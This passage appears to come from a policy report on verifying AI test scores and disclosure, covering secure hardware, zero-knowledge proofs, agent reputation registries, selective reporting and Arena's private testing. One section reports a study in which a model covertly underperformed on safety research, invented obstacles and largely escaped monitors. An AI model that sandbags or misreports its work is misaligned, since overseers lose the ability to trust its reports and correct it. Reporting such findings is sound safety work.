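Anyone reading a signed score in a log must still trust Fenwick that a particular model produced it. Secure hardware can reduce the need for that trust. *Attestable Audits* describes a design in which Calder encrypts the weights of Osprey 4 and Fenwick encrypts its questions and scoring program. Each company checks a signed statement of the software running inside a trusted execution environment before sending its encrypted files there. The hardware decrypts everything in protected memory, runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, the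 scoring program and the questions.

A public log stores the attestation. A customer can later ask Calder to run Osprey 4 inside similar hardware, which checks that the model has the same hash before the model answers. The customer then knows the score and that the answer came from the model that was tested.

The 2025 prototype was slow and expensive. It used Amazon's secure hardware to run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) that usually run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and 12 cents on a GPU without the protection. The researchers also had to compress the model because memory was limited, and it scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The design includes a separate attestation that one model is a compressed copy of another,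 but a customer might reasonably ask for the full model to be tested.

Newer hardware has removed much of this slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown on secure GPUs of less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. The prototype could not have used several secure GPUs together, which large models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, so the protection covers all of them.

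In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the idea with UK AISI and Anthropic. That trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more realistic trial. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private, on unpublished questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. AVERI encrypted the questions and evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on harmful content in a local context.

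In the pilot's design, each side has to approve the other's code before the test runs. Because some of that code may be secret, a developer can hide parts of it if the software confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Fenwick could then be confident, without reading all of Calder's code, that it wouldn't leak Fenwick's questions.

The researchers couldn't apply this check to all of Gemini's code, because rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service, and both signed and verified the attestations. Outsiders couldn't fully rebuild the underlying software to confirm that it matched the published code. The pilot showed that two organisations could protect their secrets from each other in a real company's working conditions, but AVERI still had to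 trust Google on several points. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become a bigger obstacle than computing costs.

Even an ideal version would require trusting the chip's manufacturer, which puts the secret keys into the chip and vouches for them. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from protected memory, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. An insurer might accept that risk more readily than a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty.

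### Proving a score with mathematics

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in a chip manufacturer. Calder first publishes a commitment, such as a hash, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test questions and turns each step of the calculation into equations that hold only if it did the step correctly. It uses these equations to produce a short proof, which anyone can check, that the committed weights gave the stated answers. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proposes that providers return such a proof with each answer, so that customers know which model they are using.

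*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early demonstration of a system that could handle many kinds of model. A simple image classifier took about three seconds per proof. A tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file to produce the proof. Checking it took less than three seconds. Since a language model needs a proof for each token it generates, proving a full answer would have taken far longer.

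South and colleagues suggested giving the user an answer immediately and proving it later, or only if someone challenged it. If Calder didn't know which answers people would challenge, it would risk being caught whenever it used a cheaper model. This works for checking a service in use, but a proof of a test score has to cover every answer that counts towards it.

The process takes much less time now. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds that they take between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. The figures in *Sable* (2026) work out to roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is more than 100,000 times the size of the tiny one from 2024. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, so Calder couldn't use it for a private model, but FlashProve, another recent system, does hide them and takes a similar amount of time per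 active parameter.

These speeds make some tests practical, though not all. If each of Fenwick's 300 runs produced 100,000 tokens, Calder would need to prove 30 million tokens. A single machine would take about a week at 0.02 seconds per token, or more than ten months at 0.9 seconds. Calder could divide the work among many machines, but Osprey 4 would probably be much larger than the models in these studies. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* concluded that the technique still needed research before companies could use it with the most advanced models. None of the four cloud vendors the paper examined offered the technique.

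How much a proof must cover also depends on the type of test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that committed weights give a claimed value on a fixed set of texts, which involves only the model's own calculations. In Fenwick's test, Osprey 4 issues commands and other computers respond, so a complete proof would also have to cover those computers and the scoring program. South and colleagues ran into a simpler version of this problem with programming tests, where someone has to run the code the model writes.

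The developer would see the test questions while producing a zero-knowledge proof, so secure hardware is a better choice when Fenwick wants to keep its test secret. A zero-knowledge proof is better for a public test when nobody trusts the hardware. With either method, Calder could prove ten scores and publish only the best.

### Record formats for AI agents

Most of these methods concern tests of a model. An agent in a marketplace also builds up a record of its work, and several groups have proposed formats for such records. The formats differ mainly in who can write, keep and delete entries.

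*The Agent Record* gives each agent its own log. Only someone with the agent's key or its registry login can add entries. The registry must record who controls the key, because an owner who has it could write anything in the agent's name. Other agents can sign separate statements about the agent, which it can dispute but not remove. The registry must not combine these statements into a single reputation score.

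ATEP, short for Agent Trust and Execution Passport, gives the marketplace more control. The marketplace counts an agent's completed and failed sessions, signs the totals and assigns one of four trust levels. Stone bases the totals on logs from which nobody may delete failures. Because those logs are internal, another marketplace can check who signed the passport but not whether the first one counted honestly. Stone therefore recommends treating imported totals as advisory and possibly giving new agents a trial period.

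A more basic weakness of ATEP's default rules is that an agent's level depends on how many sessions it has had, not how many succeeded. An agent with a cryptographic key reaches the "Verified" level after 50 sessions, even if it failed all of them. It may then log in to websites on a user's behalf. The passport shows the success rate separately, but software that checked only the level would miss it. The highest level, which allows purchases, requires 200 sessions and a manual review.

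Owners can also combine passports, which lets them leave one out. Suppose an agent succeeded in 190 of 200 sessions on one platform and 40 of 100 on another. Its combined success rate is about 77%. If the owner presents only the first passport, the success rate shown is 95%, even though the signatures on both passports are genuine.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum proposal, describes three registries, one for agents' identities, one for ratings and one for independent checks of their work. It uses blockchains, which are shared ledgers stored on many computers so that no single operator can rewrite them. According to the proposal, nobody can delete the hashes and links stored on the blockchain, but detailed reviews can be stored in files elsewhere. If such a file is on an ordinary website and the owner takes it down, the hash shows only that the file once existed.

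In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a broader system of identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. People dealing with an instance could use its identifier to find information such as safety certificates, and investigators could find out whom to contact after an incident. The proposal is a framework and doesn't specify a file format. It describes how deployers, the companies that put systems into use, could implement it, in which case they would write most of the information themselves.

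| Proposal | Who writes entries | Who holds them | Who can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Agent Record* | Whoever has the agent's key or registry login; other agents can add signed statements | A registry, with copies the agent can carry | Nobody without detection; corrections are new entries |
| ATEP | The marketplace | The marketplace, with a signed copy the agent can carry | The marketplace, after the agent's deletion; it can't recall copies |
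| ERC-8004 ratings | Any account except those of the agent's registered owner and operators | Public blockchains, with detailed files elsewhere | Nobody; reviewers can mark their own ratings as revoked |
| Chan and colleagues' identifiers | Mainly the deployer | The deployer or whoever runs the scheme | Depends on the scheme |

None of these is an established standard. *The Agent Record* and ATEP are Internet-Drafts, documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Publication doesn't mean the IETF has adopted or endorsed them. Both drafts expire in early 2027 unless renewed. ERC-8004 was still a proposed standard in October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), although people were already using it.

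### Evidence of real use

*The Agent Record* has one working registry, with more than 600 agents. Its maintainers want two independent programmers to build checking software from the text alone and get identical results. Nobody had done this by August 2026. Until someone does, it's hard to know whether a record from one registry would work anywhere else.

ERC-8004 has attracted far more activity, and anyone can study it through its public ledgers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only about 12,000 had both a valid description file and at least one listed service.

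| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

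ERC-8004 includes a registry for independent checks, meant to store results from secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. It wasn't running on any of the three blockchains, so the ratings were the only available evidence of an agent's behaviour.

OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, followed activity on Ethereum until 9 June and reached a similar conclusion. About 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no recorded clients, and agents rarely rated each other. OB-David acknowledged that Ethereum's fees discourage people from recording their dealings. The ledger may therefore miss a lot of real work, but someone deciding whether to hire an agent still can't use unrecorded work as evidence.

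### False reviews and colluding raters

ERC-8004 makes ratings public and permanent, but it does little to check that they are honest. The original proposal required an agent to authorise a client's rating when it accepted a task. This would have kept out strangers, but an agent could have refused to authorise clients who seemed likely to complain. The contracts now in use let almost any account submit a rating. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task.

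The numbers also don't always measure the same thing. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these were records of revenue. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 under the same label. An average of such numbers means very little, even if every reviewer is honest.

Manipulating an average is cheap. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and its owner wants to raise this to a target t. If no rating can exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings needed, rounded up, is:

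k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more perfect ratings to raise its average to 90, which would cost about three cents on the Base blockchain. Among agents whose ratings appeared to use a 0-to-100 scale, the median agent needed only one perfect rating.

The contracts don't enforce a maximum of 100, so a single extreme rating can change an average even more. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A competitor could reduce that average to zero with one rating of about −155,000. The agent could post a response, but only the competitor could revoke the rating.

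ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the rule applies only to their registered accounts, so an owner can put a little money into another account and submit the rating from there. Creating many false identities like this is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagging groups with a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove collusion, since one person might fund several others' accounts for innocent reasons. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

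Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain. A relying party therefore couldn't correct for manipulation by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

On Base, the median agent in the sample had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. That is 259 times the cost of a false rating, so manipulation could be profitable even though little money depended on these ratings.

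Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes, including fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and evidence of a real transaction for each rating. They would also limit the combined influence of accounts with the same source of funds. A median stops one extreme value from ruining a score, but an attacker who can buy ratings for less than a cent each can outnumber ten honest reviewers. Requiring proof of payment raises the attacker's cost, though two accounts with the same owner can pay each other and lose only the transaction fees. An owner could exploit ATEP in the same way by hiring their own agent for 50 trivial tasks.

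*AgentValve* assumes that some false ratings will get through and caps how much money a buyer can risk because of them. A buyer that follows a global reputation score directly has no such cap, so a rating that cost less than a cent could lead to a very large payment. A cap makes sense for purchases of data or software services, but it is less useful when the possible harm is something other than the payment, as with an agent that deletes a customer's files.

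Verified identities would make false reviewers harder to create, but someone would have to verify them and decide whom to exclude. Xiong and colleagues also suggest making reviewers deposit money that they would lose if someone successfully disputed their review. Someone would then have to hear both sides, examine the evidence and decide whether the review was false, much as a credit bureau does when a borrower disputes an entry.

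## Whether developers withhold unfavourable results

A signature or a log can't show that a developer has published every relevant result, so the case for having someone else hold the records depends partly on how often developers leave out bad results. Outsiders can't count results they haven't seen, but economists have worked out when a seller gains by hiding evidence, and several studies have looked for signs of selective reporting in published AI test results.

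### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) argues that a seller with checkable evidence usually can't gain by hiding it. In its example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100. The seller may leave the number off the label but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller gives no number, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

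The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has tested its model and has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. If only developers with scores above 0.5 publish, customers will assume that those that don't publish average 0.25. A developer with a score of 0.4 then does better by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 has published, the rest average 0.125, and more of them have a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. It ends with everyone publishing except, perhaps, a developer with the worst possible score.

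Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. Milgrom acknowledged that the result requires buyers to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Both papers also assume that disclosure costs nothing and that the seller can't lie. If these assumptions all held for AI, disclosure laws and outside record-keepers would be largely unnecessary, because customers would penalise developers that withheld results.

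Customers also have to draw the right conclusion when a developer leaves out a result. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites experiments in which people weren't sceptical enough about withheld information. If Osprey 4's system card didn't mention hacking, many customers might not ask why.

### When outsiders don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two explanations for why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describes the one that became a standard answer to the unravelling argument. Outsiders don't know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news by staying silent.

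Suppose Osprey 4's safety score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a probability p that Calder has a test result at all. If Calder has no result, it stays silent, and the model's score averages 0.5. If Calder has a result, it hides any score below some threshold t. Customers can't distinguish these cases, so their best estimate of the score of a silent developer's model is a weighted average:

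E(score | silence) = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Hidden results occur with probability pt and average t/2, which gives the second term on top. Calder publishes whenever its score is better than the customers' estimate, so at the threshold the two are equal. Setting the expression equal to t and solving gives:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Probability that a result exists (p) | Developers hide scores below (t) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
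|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, t falls to 0 and the unravelling result holds again. But the share of developers hiding a result is about the same when p is 0.9 as when it is 0.5, because more developers have a result to hide, even though each of them is less likely to hide it. Hiding becomes rare only when customers are almost certain that a test took place.

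Outsiders can be more certain that a large AI company has run some tests than others. Few people would believe that OpenAI or Google had released a major model without testing its hacking ability, so silence on that subject would look suspicious. But hardly anyone outside a company would expect it to test whether the model sabotages one particular kind of internal project, so the company could keep a bad result quiet without attracting attention.

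### Registering tests before they start

With a public register of tests, a developer that withheld a bad result could no longer pass as one that hadn't tested. In February, Calder would register the test of Osprey 4, listing the checkpoint's identifier, the subject, the number of runs, the scoring rule and a date for reporting. By June, customers would know that a result existed, so p would equal 1 for that test and they would treat a missing score as a bad one. Calder wouldn't have to reveal anything dangerous, because the entry could give the subject and dates without the tasks.

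Even an incomplete register would help. Suppose half of all developers run a test, and the register captures 80% of those tests, whatever their results. In the model, developers publish all the registered results, and the share of developers hiding a result falls from 21% to about 5%. But customers also have more reason to believe that a developer with no entry never ran the test, so the threshold below which developers hide an unregistered result rises from 0.41 to 0.48.

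A voluntary register would probably capture much less than 80%. Abrams, Libgober and List (2020), in *Research Registries*, found that researchers had registered fewer than 10% of randomised trials in economics, and only half of those before the trial began. A developer gains little from registering a test if customers will believe a good unregistered result anyway. Either the law would therefore have to require registration, or those who rely on the results, such as insurers, would have to disregard unregistered ones.

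Somebody would also have to decide which tests must be registered. A reasonable rule might cover every test by an outside organisation and every test the developer uses to decide on a release. Fenwick could register its own test, so Calder couldn't leave it out. The rule would be harder to enforce for internal tests, because Calder could try a test informally and register it only if the first results looked good.

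Plans registered in advance are still rare in AI. The reporting format from Reuel and colleagues includes a field for linking to such a plan, but leaves the plans themselves to separate registration systems.

Whether hidden tests undermine a claim depends on how broad the claim is. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) gives the example of a researcher who tests 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and finds one only for green. The researcher can't hide the other 19 tests and claim that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, because with 20 chances of a false alarm, each test would have to meet a standard 20 times stricter. A claim about green jelly beans alone doesn't depend on the other tests. Similarly, if Calder tests 20 kinds of misuse and publishes only the one that went well, it can make a sound claim about that kind of misuse,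 but not about the safety of the whole model.

A standard template could make gaps visible without a register. In one version of the model in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, an editor reserves a labelled space for each study in advance, and the space stays empty if someone suppresses the result. A system card could work the same way if every developer had to fill in each subject on a fixed list or mark it as blank.

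### Costs, penalties and the choice not to test

A register doesn't help when a developer stays silent because publishing is expensive. In a model Smith describes, publishing costs c, and a developer publishes only if its result beats what buyers would assume from silence by at least c. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, developers hide every score below 2c. If publishing costs Calder the equivalent of 0.1 on the score, it hides any result below 0.2, even though everyone knows the result exists. The cost might come from staff time, legal review or revealing secrets that competitors could use.

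A result can also be good news for one reader and bad news for another. A high hacking score might impress customers who want to find security flaws but worry a regulator. Smith mentions models in which good news leads another party to act against the company, such as a competitor entering the market. In one of them, the company discloses only moderate results. A developer that feared both disappointing customers and attracting regulators' attention might also publish only moderate scores, so a missing score doesn't always mean that the AI system performed badly.

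Some penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes damages to buyers for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, made the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller says nothing. Fines like those in California and New York don't compensate customers, so they shouldn't have this effect, but a law that let customers sue over hidden test results might.

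A developer can also avoid bad results by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is compulsory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't distinguish a seller who hasn't tested from one hiding a bad result, so the seller may as well test and publish. If disclosure is compulsory and everyone obeys, buyers can infer that a silent seller has no result, and they treat the product as average.

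*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) reaches a related conclusion. A biased researcher whose audience can't see how much research was done has to do more of it than if the audience could, and ends up publishing everything. The extra work makes the researcher worse off but can benefit society, so compulsory disclosure can do harm by making that work unnecessary. These results depend on an audience that is suspicious when nothing is disclosed. If customers are as trusting as the experiments suggest, a developer can skip the test or hide the result under a voluntary system too.

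Developers that do test can choose a test that reveals little. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that when sellers choose the information they provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A statement that a model falls below a company's "High" risk threshold works like a pass, because readers don't learn how close the model came to the threshold. In the paper's economic model, a public authority could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

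### Reporting the best of many results

A developer can also mislead without lying by running a test repeatedly and publishing only the best score. If each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of n scores averages n/(n + 1), so the best of ten averages 0.91, compared with 0.5 for a single run. Customers who think Calder ran the test once will greatly overestimate the model.

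Knowing the number of runs solves much of the problem. Milgrom considered a salesman with N pieces of data and a buyer who has time to look at only k of them. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A buyer who doesn't know N can't make this adjustment. Milgrom suggested studying that case but didn't do so himself.

*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) examines "continuous disclosure", a rule under which a seller who reveals one result must also reveal every earlier one, but may hide later ones. Under this rule, Calder couldn't publish its seventh run without the first six, so customers would see how many attempts it had needed. It could still stop after a lucky run or conceal the eighth. An append-only log with numbered runs could enforce the rule, as long as Calder couldn't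 start a second log.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of best-of-many testing in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model with a 100-point lead should beat its rival in about 64% of votes, ignoring ties.

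In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under code names. They found ten from Google, none from academic laboratories, and 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. The operator let companies see the scores of these unreleased models privately and publish only the score of the version they released.

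The counts are approximate because, according to TechCrunch, the researchers identified the private models by asking each one which company had made it, and models sometimes get this wrong. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and explains that the project grew out of Cohere's experience there.

The two sides disagree most about how much a company gains by choosing its best variant. Singh and colleagues simulated the choice but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of the findings and about 50 points for 20 in the detailed text. LMArena, the operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had picked the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

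Most of this disagreement comes down to one number. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten should exceed the average by about 1.54σ, the best of 20 by 1.87σ and the best of 50 by 2.25σ. Working backwards from each estimate gives the spread it implies:

| Estimate | Variants tested | Gain from choosing the best | Implied spread (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
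| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | About 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, detailed text | 20 | About 50 points | 27 points |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 points | 5 points |

By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a spread of about six points after 3,000 votes. LMArena's estimate is therefore about right if the variants are all equally good and the highest score is due to luck. Larger gains require real differences between the variants.

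Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the scores don't conflict. But a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With only one pair of each kind, the experiment can't show how large the benefit usually is.

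LMArena's main defence was that any advantage from luck fades as people cast new votes after a model's release, so a lasting advantage must come from a version that voters prefer. It argued that helping companies find their best version is a useful service. However, the version voters prefer may not be the best at a customer's work, or even the version the customer gets. Meta's high-ranking entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download.

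Singh and colleagues also described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. But developers benefit from private tests beyond the published score, because they also receive users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

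The researchers asked the operator to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a few variants at a time, such as three. The operator has done neither. Arena's policy in force from 30 April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows developers to test several unreleased variants, withdraw them and receive the results privately. A model tested this way now has a preliminary score until it receives enough votes after its release. Once a test of a public model has begun, developers can't stop it.

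Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had effectively retired 205 models, though its official list had only 47. These changes make the published scores more accurate, but readers still can't see how many variants a company tried. The study shows that major developers used a system that let them discard scores, and that discarding scores could improve their rankings. It doesn't show that they do the same with safety tests, where they have different motives and usually run the tests themselves.

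### Late reports and missing details

Several developers have released models before publishing their safety results, or without publishing any. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. All three companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024.

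A late report doesn't prove that the results were bad, because the company may have been slow to write up tests it finished on time, or may have rushed the launch before finishing them. But many customers choose a model in the first few weeks after launch, before a late report comes out. California's reporting requirement now makes a missing report much easier to notice, but a report published on time can still omit the worst result.

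Reviews of published reports have found many other gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025 and scored each from 0 to 2 on how fully it covered nine subjects. The scores measured only disclosure, not the quality of the tests. The average was 0.86. Reports usually explained what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but rarely what access and resources the evaluators had (0.35) or how they were chosen and paid (0.15).

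The 13 reports from developers averaged 0.80 and the seven from outside evaluators and government institutes averaged 0.98, a smaller gap than one might expect. None of those seven earned any points for explaining how the evaluator had been chosen and paid. Scores also varied within companies, with averages for four Google documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. This variation looks more like the lack of a shared standard than a coordinated effort to hide things.

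*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and tested a standard summary on three models. The summary for one version of Qwen3 listed 63 languages and 11 tests of ability, but the space for safety tests was blank. The summary for a version of OLMo 2 had one safety score. Neither included an outside risk assessment. A blank space could mean that nobody ran the test or that someone ran it and kept the result private, and in Dye's model this uncertainty makes hiding results profitable.

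The largest recent survey, by Reuel and colleagues in June 2026, suggests that outsiders rarely have a second result to compare. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers could compare different organisations' results on the same measure in 181 cases. In 94 of these (52%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

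Those differences could come from selective reporting, but also from different prompts, settings or software, and most reports don't give enough detail to tell. Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The low safety figure is mildly reassuring about public safety benchmarks, which anyone can run on a released model. It is little evidence about tests of unreleased models or internal use, where the developer may be the only one with a result.

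The surveys also can't measure withholding directly, because they count missing settings and context in published results. A developer could fill in every field for five good results and leave out a sixth test entirely, and its reports would still score well.

### Damaging findings that developers published

Developers have published results that make them look bad. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released findings from tests each had run on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one set of tests for made-up answers, which kept their error rate low but made them less useful.

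OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card four months earlier. This shows that a developer's silence can leave customers unaware of a weakness that a competent outsider could find, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had found the problem and hidden it. The exchange is also weak evidence of either company's willingness to publish bad news about itself, because each published results about a competitor.

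OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is stronger evidence, because an outsider would have struggled to discover its main finding. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on improving AI's abilities. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

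The report also disclosed that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour, which grew during reinforcement learning, and that the company couldn't identify the exact cause. OpenAI said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Its decision to publish such an embarrassing report suggests that it doesn't try to hide every damaging safety result. Anthropic's correction of its own risk ratings suggests the same about Anthropic.

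Yet a developer can publish some bad results and still hide worse ones. In the worked example with p at 0.5, a developer publishes a below-average score of 0.42 and hides a score of 0.40. Customers who saw only the published scores would find many disappointing ones and might conclude that developers were hiding nothing. They also can't tell whether a developer that published one damaging result had only that one or had five.

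Evidence from other industries suggests that the simple models overestimate how often companies withhold bad news. Smith cites a study which found that the models can't explain how often managers forecast bad news about their own companies. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may also want a reputation for honesty or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. AI companies have similar reasons to disclose, and many of their employees care about safety and might resign or go to the press if a bad result were hidden. These pressures are weaker when few employees know about a result, as with a test that three people ran and nobody wrote up.

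Comparing public reports with private ones gives more direct evidence of whether developers withhold unfavourable results, but there have been few chances to do it. OpenAI's redactions to METR's GPT-5 report didn't affect its conclusions. Anthropic described its research speedup in a flattering way, but this is much less serious than concealing a disaster. Both comparisons involved material that the companies had agreed to show METR, so they provide little evidence about what the companies withheld from it.

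A regulator with a register of tests could get a fairer estimate by choosing entries at random and comparing the results with what the developer had published. If a developer had hidden 10% of its registered results, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time.

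## What changes when someone other than the maker holds the record

Medicine has much more experience with outside record-keeping than AI does. For decades, drug companies have had to send trial results to a regulator regardless of what they publish in journals, so researchers can compare the regulator's records with the published results. The United States has also tried public registers, reporting deadlines and confidential government databases for medical records. These measures exposed a lot of selective disclosure, but weak enforcement and secrecy limited their effect.

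### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in journals

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use in its application. It files a plan in advance for what it will measure and how it will analyse the data. It then reports the results using those methods and gives the FDA the raw data so that the agency's statisticians can check the analysis. The FDA will therefore know if the company drops a failed trial or redefines success after seeing the results.

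*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the articles that doctors could read. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. A trial counted as positive if the FDA judged that the drug had beaten a placebo on the main measure chosen in advance. "Questionable" trials had mixed or inconclusive results.

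| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) were positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked stronger in the articles, with an average advantage over a placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the files.

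Eleven articles presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. Nine left out the result on the planned main measure, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result. Turner and colleagues could tell this because the FDA had the original plans.

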